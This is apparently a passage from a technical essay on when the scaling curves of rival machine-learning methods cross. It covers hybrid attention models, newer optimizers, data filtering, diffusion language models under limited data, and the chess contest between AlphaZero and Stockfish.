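Several newer designs replace full attention with a fixed-size memory, so their computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than the square of that length. They include state-space models, such as Mamba, and linear attention, which compresses the records of past tokens into one matrix. The xLSTM in the previous section works similarly.

Gu and Dao (2023) compared their Mamba design with a strong transformer recipe on models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba's loss matched the transformer's across this range, and a version with about 3 billion parameters did as well on standard tests as transformers twice its size. These results suggested that models might be able to drop attention without performing worse.

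*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks. Average loss hid their weakness on tasks that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it, such as finding one person's number in a long phone book, where they did worse than the transformer. A transformer can access the right line when the question comes, but a model with a fixed memory has to select what to store before it has processed the question.

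Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention, 43% were state-space layers and the rest were ordinary processing layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. A few attention layers were enough for looking up information, and layers that need less compute handled most of the other processing.

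How much full attention a model needs may depend on scale. In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released a large model that used linear attention in seven of every eight attention layers. It kept linear attention in M1, released in June, but returned to full attention in M2, released in October. The company said that its small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests, but that larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. That is a reversal with scale, although the evidence is the company's own account, not published curves. Also in October, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported the opposite in *Kimi Linear*. Its hybrid, with three linear layers for each full-attention layer, beat a full-attention model when both were trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two companies used different kinds and proportions of linear attention,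 so both results could be right.

By late 2026 hybrids were a mainstream choice in open models, according to *ArchSpace*, which uses two, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, as its baselines. Qwen3.5 has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, for each layer of full attention. OLMo3 has three layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens for each layer of full attention. *ArchSpace* fitted curves to each design at up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and the curves predicted loss to within 0.5% for runs with up to ten times as much compute.

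Those larger runs allow a rough comparison of the two mixes. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the OLMo3 design had a loss of 2.613, while interpolating between two Qwen3.5 runs gives about 2.585. That gap is equivalent to using about 1.3 times the compute. After further training on long texts, a Qwen3.5 model with a billion parameters scored 57.0 on a test of retrieval from 64,000 tokens, against 36.1 for OLMo3. Qwen3.5 had an advantage in that comparison, because OLMo3 reused settings tuned for Qwen3.5 and had about 16% less compute. *ArchSpace* has no baseline that uses full attention in every layer, so these results can't show whether either hybrid would beat one.

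### Newer optimizers and AdamW

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's measured errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the change to each parameter separately, according to the recent size of its gradients (the signals for how to adjust it). Muon, introduced in 2024, updates each matrix of parameters as a unit. It averages recent gradients into an update matrix, then adjusts that matrix so the update is about equally large in all directions instead of concentrated in a few.

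Moonshot AI's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) fitted loss curves for Muon and AdamW, using models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. With compute C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the fitted loss is 2.506·C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608·C^(−0.054) for AdamW. At C = 1, Muon has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.1. But AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as compute grows, so the gain shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute, and the curves cross near 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Rounding in the exponents alone could put the crossing as low as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or as high as 10³⁷ FLOP.

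Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a much faster decline. They compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the usual amount of data for each size. They tuned each optimizer carefully because earlier studies had often given AdamW poor settings. Changing only the learning rate in one widely used recipe could double AdamW's speed. The best newer optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, the advantage would disappear at around 3 billion parameters.

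A few months later, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. For each optimizer, they worked out how the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) should change as a network gets wider and deeper. Under these rules, Muon kept a roughly 1.4-fold gain over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gain quickly disappeared as the models grew.

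Part of the decline in Wen's study may therefore have come from the settings. For their largest models, Wen and colleagues extrapolated settings from smaller ones because a full search would have been too expensive. But Qiu's experiments cover only a sevenfold range of model size and end at about the same size as Wen's, so they don't establish that the gain persists in models a hundred times larger. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, with a variant of Muon. This shows that the optimizer works at that scale, but not how much worse AdamW would have done.

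Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls towards zero. Similarly, in *ArchSpace*, runs with lower learning rates had lower loss during the main phase of training, but a run with a higher rate finished best. Stopping a comparison early can therefore produce the wrong winner, even at the right scale.

Muon applies only to matrices, so most people who use it also use AdamW for the remaining parameters, such as those that store the vocabulary. The models in *ArchSpace* are trained with both.

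### Recipes and hybrids

In three of the contests, a different training recipe changed the forecast. Longer training removed the predicted decline of mixtures of experts, better recipes helped image networks of both kinds, and better rules for adjusting settings kept Muon's advantage from shrinking. *How to scale your HEP ML models* gives a general reason, which is that a curve measured with fixed settings reflects both how the method scales and how those settings become less suitable as the budget grows. If the settings suit one method better than its rival, the curves can cross even when they would not cross with both methods well tuned.

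People also combined rival types of image network, sequence model and optimizer, as chess programmers did when they added neural networks to their search engines. Combining methods is easiest when they have different strengths and fit into the same system, as attention and linear-time layers do. Developers then have to decide how much of each method to use rather than predict which will win, and the best proportion may also change with scale.

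These cases were chosen because later results differed from the early ones, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Some early findings have held up. Vision transformers gain on convolutional networks as data increase, and pure linear-time models have trouble with exact recall. The early curves were a better guide to each method's strengths than to which method people would eventually use.

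## Crossings that appear when data are limited and compute is not

In most of the comparisons so far, language models trained with more compute also had more text to learn from. That may not continue, because *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by only 3% a year, while training compute grows roughly fourfold. When new text runs short, developers can still use extra compute by training larger models or by training on the same text repeatedly. Some methods benefit from this much more than others, so their curves can cross.

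### What repeated passes add

Each further pass over the same data improves a model less. The benefit fades faster for some methods than for others, so a method that learns slowly at first can overtake a faster one if it keeps improving for longer.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe a formula for this that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023. It converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

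D′ = U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R* a constant fitted to each method. While R is much smaller than R*, another pass is worth almost as much as new text. However many passes there are, the total is never worth more than 1 + R* times the original text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, estimated R* at about 31 for ordinary language models and about 500 for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words. By the formula, 100 passes are worth about 31 times the original text to an ordinary model and 91 times to a diffusion model.

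The formula leaves out *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and rose for the rest of a 100-pass run. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version the penalty is P·R·N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant, so overfitting is worse for large models and small datasets.

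Lovelace and colleagues' formula correctly predicted a crossing between two weight decay settings of the same method. A weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual strength, cut P by about 70% but gave a higher loss when the model saw each token only once. The formula placed the crossing at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP for 500 million. The researchers then trained models with the size and number of passes that the formula recommended for each setting. Lower perplexity is better.

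| Unique tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Perplexity, usual weight decay | Perplexity, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

With 10¹⁹ FLOP, strong weight decay is clearly better on 250 million tokens and slightly worse on 500 million, so a crossing point stated only in terms of compute would be wrong for one of the two datasets.

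### Filtered and unfiltered web data

Raw web data contains a lot of spam and broken text, so developers usually filter it before training. A strict filter leaves better data but less of it, so a long training run has to repeat it more often.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They took 128 million pairs from the web and filtered them to keep the 10% or so whose image and caption matched best. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on unfiltered data did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, while the other had seen each of its pairs only three or four times.

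The best level of strictness also changed gradually with the budget. Of several filters based on the same matching score, the strictest were best at 32 million samples and the loosest was worst, but at 640 million samples the order reversed. Goyal and colleagues warn that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool of data. CLIP learns by comparing images with one another's captions, so ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons.

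Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found a similar reversal in language models. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared unfiltered text with the output of five filters on the smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
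|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these checks and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and that a classifier scores as high quality | 2.1% |

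For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any of the five filters. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters. The crossings came earlier in training for larger models. A model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text was still behind after about 150 passes, and nothing in its curve suggested that it would ever catch up with the first four filters. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic text, so training on unfiltered text had made the larger models better at predicting clean text.

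DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens, which may have been too few for a fair test. When Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, the unfiltered sample still gave better results once the models were large enough. They also added junk to the unfiltered text. Pages with shuffled words eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model, except that with eight times as much junk as real text, the model had not caught up by the end of training.

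Their theoretical explanation treats the model as a matrix of limited rank, meaning that it can represent only r independent patterns. Suppose the data mix several tasks whose inputs never overlap. The lowest possible error is then

noise + σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ

where the σ's measure the strength of the ρ patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. A small model has to leave some patterns out, so junk can take the place of something useful. Once r is at least ρ, the model can represent everything and the junk does no harm. But the calculation assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't explain why unfiltered text would actually help. The likely reason is that the discarded pages contain information that the filtered text lacks.

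False statements are different, because a larger model would learn those too. Mohri and colleagues used a language model to check web pages on four academic subjects and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. This suggests that a filter would have few falsehoods to remove, at least in those subjects.

### How far the filtering result extends

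The full Common Crawl pool behind these samples has 240 trillion tokens. To estimate when it would be better to leave it unfiltered, Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossing moved as the pool grew, comparing unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. For a billion-parameter model, the curves crossed after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger required about 150 times as much training. With 80 million parameters, the curves crossed on the smallest pool but not on the largest, so reaching the crossing on a larger pool also requires a larger model.

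They extended these results in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. Both put the crossing near 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimated that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and cited a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

Both estimates use the same measured crossings, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The estimates also describe very different training runs. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 600 tokens per parameter would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool, while four passes would mean about 170 trillion parameters. Each line is fitted to at most five points, one per model size, and some of those points come from extending curves that had not yet crossed.

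The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments, and the gap in compute is much wider. The longest runs took two or three days on eight H200 chips, enough for at most about 2 × 10²¹ operations, so 10³⁰ FLOP is roughly 500 million times more. A small bend in the trend could move the crossing by several factors of ten. A filter looser than RefinedWeb might also still beat no filter at 10³⁰ FLOP. The experiments are good evidence that the best filter gets looser as compute grows relative to data, but weak evidence for any particular budget at which filtering stops being useful.

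### Diffusion models and next-word models

An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a passage of L tokens is the sum of −log p(x_i | earlier tokens) over all L tokens.

A *masked diffusion* model learns by filling in gaps. For each passage, the training program picks a random rate r between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability r, and asks the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The loss is

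−(1/r)·Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens)

summed over the hidden tokens and averaged over many random choices of r and of which tokens to hide. To write text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

Repeated text is more useful to a diffusion model than to a next-word model because the diffusion model learns by predicting randomly hidden tokens. A passage of L tokens gives a next-word model the same L prediction problems on every pass, but there are 2^L ways to hide its tokens, so a diffusion model almost always gets a new problem. However, the diffusion model learns more slowly from each pass, because on average only half the tokens are hidden and it has to learn to predict them in many different orders.

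On new text, diffusion models need much more compute than next-word models to perform equally well. A widely quoted estimate was 16 times as much. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models and got 17.8 times with the usual scoring method. That method gives only an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss, and an exact method reduced the figure to 12.8. Newer designs that write text in short blocks reduced it further, to 3.0 for blocks of four tokens. The fitted curves for next-word and standard diffusion models would cross only near 4 × 10³⁶ FLOP, so with unlimited new text the next-word model keeps its lead at any practical scale.

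Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the curves crossed much earlier when text was limited. They trained 100 next-word models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. On 100 million tokens, the best next-word model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. In a larger test on 500 million tokens, the diffusion model scored higher on seven of nine tasks.

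In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, counting repeats, and varied the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. Diffusion overtook next-word prediction when there were up to 1.5 billion unique tokens. With more, no crossing occurred before training ended. The crossing came earlier with larger models and slightly later with higher-quality text. In much longer runs of up to 1,000 passes over the data, diffusion models eventually overfitted too.

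They also trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of code, mostly Python. Diffusion moved ahead early in training on one programming test but only near the end on another. The choice of measure also matters for next-word models, whose scores on multiple-choice tests often kept rising after their loss had started to get worse. Loss penalises overconfidence, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks first.

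### Whether the next-word models had a fair test

Both 2025 studies used weight decay of 0.1, a common value for training on new text. Kim and colleagues had found this far too weak for repeated text. With 200 million tokens and the usual settings, a next-word model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When Kim's team tuned weight decay, raising it about 30-fold for the largest models, larger models again did better than smaller ones.

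Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested several remedies for overfitting on 600-million-parameter models trained for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Average accuracy on six tests was 46.8% for the ordinary next-word model and 48.1% for the diffusion model. Hiding some of the next-word model's input at random raised its score to 48.0%, which suggests that random hiding was the main source of diffusion's advantage. The next-word model scored 50.0% with weight decay raised to 0.5, and 51.3% with light dropout. But Gao and colleagues did not give the diffusion model the same remedies, so these results don't show that next-word models are better when both are well tuned.

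In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. The table shows the loss of models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Next-word model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Most of diffusion's apparent advantage therefore came from a weak baseline. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on loss, so the remaining gap of 0.06 doesn't show that the next-word model is better. In Wang and colleagues' fits at 10²⁰ FLOP, exact scoring lowers a diffusion model's loss by about 0.05, which would remove most of such a gap. Xu and colleagues also chose the weight decay to suit the next-word model. If both models were tuned as well as possible, the curves might cross or might only converge.

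Next-word models can also use part of the diffusion method. Xu and colleagues took a next-word model that already had strong weight decay and also trained it on partly hidden text. They estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Chen and colleagues combined random wrong words in the input, reversed text and predictions of words further ahead, which lowered their small model's best loss from 4.015 to 3.805. Their baseline had even weaker weight decay than usual, so some of that gain might disappear with better tuning.

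Kim and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that next-word methods could reach with 200 million tokens of training data. A single model, however large, would get no lower than 3.43, while averaging the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models could reach 3.27. Averaging just three such models gave a loss below 3.43. A diffusion model that overtook the best single next-word model might therefore still have a higher loss than a group of them.

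### How new data would move the crossings

Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute at which diffusion overtakes next-word prediction grows as U^2.17, where U is the amount of unique data, so doubling the data raises it about 4.5-fold. Whether developers ever reach the crossing depends on how fast their supply of text grows. If they had enough new text to follow the Chinchilla approach, their compute would grow roughly as U², slightly too slowly to catch up with the crossing. If text grows by only 3% a year, the compute needed to reach the crossing rises by about 7% a year while the compute developers use quadruples, so they would eventually reach it.

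The exponent comes from only a fourfold range of dataset sizes, and a true value slightly below 2 would reverse the conclusion for the Chinchilla approach. For 10 billion unique tokens, the formula predicts a crossing near 10²⁴ FLOP, but Ni and colleagues' programming models had crossed by about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The comparison is loose because the formula is for the lowest loss at any model size, while Ni and colleagues compared test scores at one size. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the formula for datasets of trillions of tokens. Both studies also used weak weight decay, and a better-tuned next-word model would move the crossing to a larger budget or remove it.

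Synthetic text could also change the filtering result, and its effect would depend on why unfiltered text helps. If unfiltered text helps because it contains information missing from the filtered text, Mohri and colleagues expect that adding synthetic text to the filtered set would only delay the crossing. If it helps mainly by making memorisation harder, high-quality synthetic text might do that better, and the unfiltered pool might never give better results.

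## Search and knowledge in chess, Go and Hex programs

Chess programs have competed under equal time limits since the 1970s, so they provide a much longer record of rival methods than language models do. Some programs search quickly with little knowledge of the game, while others use more knowledge and search more slowly. In 2017 AlphaZero, a slow program that used more knowledge, beat the leading fast one. The fast program regained the lead within three years, after adding a small neural network, although the new method had seemed to overtake the old one for good.

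Strength in games is usually given as an *Elo rating*. A player rated D points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 240-point lead gives 80%.

### How a program searches

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead at its own moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those and so on. One move by one player is a *ply*. The program can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and uses an *evaluator* to estimate who is winning. It then works back from these estimates, assuming each player picks the move best for them. For many years the evaluator in Stockfish, the leading open-source program, was a weighted sum of hand-written features such as material, king safety and pawn structure.

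*Alpha-beta search* gets the same answer as a full search while skipping branches that can't affect it. Suppose the program has found a move that puts it a pawn ahead and then examines a second move. If the first reply to the second move leaves the program a pawn behind, that move is already worse than the first, and the program can ignore the other replies. With b moves available in each position, a full search to d plies examines b^d positions. If alpha-beta looks at the best moves first, it examines only about 2·b^(d/2). For 35 moves and 8 plies, that is 3 million positions instead of 2 trillion. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reported that most strong programs come close to this best case.

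*Monte Carlo tree search* explores the tree of possible moves unevenly, through thousands of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks a move that has done well on average or has been tried few times. When it reaches a new position, it estimates that position's value and updates the averages along its path with the estimate. Early versions estimated the value by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses a neural network, which also gives each move a probability and so directs the search towards promising moves.

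Alpha-beta search passes single values up the tree, so one position that the evaluator badly overrates can decide the move, whereas Monte Carlo search averages over many positions, and the evaluator's errors tend to cancel out.

Deeper search can make up for missing knowledge. An evaluator that only counts pieces will misjudge a position where a knight is about to attack the king and queen together, but searching a few plies deeper will show that the queen is lost. An evaluator that recognises such threats can judge the position correctly without the extra search. A program that could search every line to the end of the game would need no knowledge beyond the rules, while one with a perfect evaluator would need to search only one ply. But a more elaborate evaluator takes longer to run, so the program examines fewer positions per second.

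### What more search is worth

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson measured the value of search by playing 20-game matches between versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in search depth. A three-ply Belle scored 4 points against a four-ply one, and a four-ply Belle scored 5.5 against a five-ply one. He then matched versions with depths from four to nine plies against one another. Each extra ply added about 250 rating points at first, or 100 points for each doubling of speed, but added less once the rating passed 2000. Matches of 20 games are too short to show where the curve of rating against depth bends, because a score of 4 out of 20 could come from a true gap of anywhere between about 60 and 420 points. Thompson said in 2005 that he had been on the steep part of the curve and couldn't tell where it would flatten.

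Several later experiments found no flattening in chess. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) reported in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring about 80%, while in Othello and checkers each extra ply helped less than the one before, but they argued that returns diminish in chess too. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) tested all three games and attributed the apparent straight line to peculiarities of chess and chess programs. Ernst Heinz later tested for decreasing returns in a large self-play experiment with the program Fritz, and Haworth (2003) recalculated the statistics and found stronger support for decreasing returns than Heinz had thought. Guid and Bratko used three programs to analyse over 40,000 positions from grandmaster games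 and found that the pattern of diminishing returns depends partly on the quality of the evaluator.

Adding knowledge also has diminishing returns. When researchers added chess knowledge to the program Phoenix step by step, one simple routine for space and mobility provided almost half the total gain, and later additions took more effort and helped less. Marsland and Björnsson note in a survey that faster search, by contrast, greatly strengthened even programs with elementary knowledge. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves, and then won the playoff convincingly.

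Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a hobbyist experiment, gives the clearest picture of the whole curve. It pitted Stockfish 8, released in 2016, against copies of itself with half as much search, then kept halving the search, for 12 halvings in all. Each row of the table has one-sixteenth as much search as the row above.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Loss from the row above |
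|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

The individual steps are noisy because some matches had only 100 games, but the overall bend is far too large to be chance. Where the curve bends depends on the program. Stockfish 8 gained only 28 points when it went from about 2 million to 4 million positions per move, while Houdini 3 gained 79 in a similar test.

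This bend is a reason to expect the performance curves of fast and slow programs to cross. Suppose a better evaluator adds 100 points when the number of positions searched is held fixed, but halves the program's speed. At several million positions per move, halving the search lowers Stockfish 8's rating by less than 30 points, so the better evaluator makes the program stronger overall. At 8,500 positions, the loss is 335 points, and the program is stronger with the simpler evaluator. The slow program should therefore overtake the fast one as computers improve, unless the benefit of its knowledge shrinks as quickly as the loss from searching less. Here, unlike in Sutton's bitter lesson, scarce computation favours the program with less knowledge, because applying knowledge takes computation.

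### AlphaZero against Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started with random play and the rules of chess and learned from 44 million games against itself. Its network learned to predict the winner and the moves its own search preferred, so each improvement in the network improved the search that produced the next round of training games. At one second per move, AlphaZero passed Stockfish 8 after four hours of training.

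After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times at one minute per move, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion program that, like Stockfish, used alpha-beta search.

In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues also plotted strength against thinking time, the comparison most relevant to a crossing. AlphaZero's curve was steeper than Stockfish's in chess and Elmo's in shogi. They showed the slopes only in graphs, without numerical estimates, and wrote that AlphaZero "scaled more effectively with thinking time". They took the steeper curves as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for such games.

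Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions in a comment published by Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*. A fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from saving time for critical positions, an ability its developers had put a lot of work into. The version was a year old and ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed, was far too small for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. His description of AlphaZero's hardware was true of its training, which used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games, but it played the match on one machine with four TPUs.

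Stockfish's small hash table probably hurt it more as its thinking time increased, because a longer search fills the table more completely. This would have made its performance curve flatter than it would be with a larger table.

The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reported a new match under conditions that chess24 called "much more rigorous".

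| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores, as in the 2016 computer championship |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead implied by the score | 100 Elo | 52 Elo |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's rating lead halved. But AlphaZero still won about 26 games for every one it lost. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong book of opening moves.

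AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and in shogi it won 46% of games against Elmo with a hundredth of the time. In these tests Silver and colleagues reduced only AlphaZero's time and always gave its opponents the full amount, so the results are weak evidence of how steeply the opponents' performance rose with thinking time. The evidence that AlphaZero gained more from extra time still comes mainly from the disputed 2017 conditions.

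Equal thinking time doesn't mean equal computation. Stockfish can't use graphics chips, and AlphaZero's network runs poorly without them or similar hardware. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) compares the speed of one of DeepMind's TPUs to that of a high-end consumer graphics card, but says the designs aren't directly comparable. The thinking-time axis also leaves out the computation used for training, which the network needs before it can play.

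### Stockfish gets a neural network

Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, and by January 2019 it could beat Stockfish 8. It then played newer versions of Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where the two best programs play a 100-game final with long thinking times. The table shows some of the finals since then.

| Season and end date | Winner | Runner-up | Winner's wins, draws and losses |
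|---|---|---|---|
| 14, February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 10, 81, 9 |
| 15, May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 14, 79, 7 |
| 16, October 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 14, 81, 5 |
| 17, April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 17, 71, 12 |
| 18, July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 23, 61, 16 |
| 19, October 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 18, 73, 9 |
| 21, August 2021 | Stockfish | Leela | 19, 74, 7 |
| 25, October 2023 | Stockfish | Leela | 27, 50, 23 |
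| 28, September 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 36, 43, 21 |
| 29, April 2026 | Stockfish | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 |

The title changed hands in four of the five finals from Season 14 to Season 18 if AllieStein's appearance is ignored, but the two programs were about equally strong, and the margins were narrow enough that luck could explain much of the alternation. The hardware also changed for Season 17, when the organisers doubled the processor cores for programs like Stockfish and gave neural programs four graphics cards.

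Stockfish won Season 18 with its hand-written evaluator. A month later, on August 6, 2020, its developers added a neural one called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which shogi programmers had invented. Silver and colleagues had noted in 2017 that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had never been able to compete with those using faster, hand-written evaluators. NNUE runs quickly on an ordinary processor because it is small and because a move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only the parts of the network that depend on them. The developers trained the network to predict the evaluations that a moderately deep search gave millions of positions. The network therefore stores some of the results of past searches as knowledge.

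Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second as the old one but was clearly stronger. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the hand-written evaluator, both using the same search. The network gained 93 rating points in 60,000 very fast games on one thread, and 89 in 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads. The rating gain barely changed with up to 16 times the computation, although draws became more common and the ratio of wins to losses rose from 2.8 to 4.8. Extra search adds less to the rating at higher levels, so a constant rating gain probably means a growing compute-equivalent gain.

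Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19* describes the prospect of adding such a network as a radical change to the program's architecture. In 2023 the developers removed the hand-written evaluator, which by then was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

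Stockfish has won all 12 TCEC finals from Season 18 to Season 29. But Leela has won some of the championship's shorter events, including two in 2024, and lost a cup final in November 2026 by five wins to four, with 15 draws. Stockfish's opponent in the latest main final was Reckless, which, like Stockfish, combines alpha-beta search with a small network.

### What the chess reversal refutes

Chess shows that a crossing need not last while people are still improving both methods. Monte Carlo search with a large network was ahead of alpha-beta search in 2018, but alpha-beta search had retaken the lead by 2020. Nobody could have predicted this from the steeper curve in the 2017 paper, because the program that retook the lead did not exist yet.

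Among the fixed programs of 2017, Stockfish 8 lost to AlphaZero at one minute per move and at three hours per game, and nobody has found a longer time limit at which it wins. Their crossing may well be permanent at any practical scale. Mathematically, the question is moot because chess is finite. With unlimited time, both methods could in principle search to the end of the game and play perfectly, so they would tie.

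The answer for families of methods also depends on how the methods are grouped. The lead reversed between two kinds of search, but learned evaluators have stayed ahead of hand-written ones since 2020. Their lead has grown, though probably in part because developers stopped working on the hand-written evaluator. A forecast that learned evaluation would win has held up much better than a forecast that AlphaZero's whole design would win.

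### New programs on old machines

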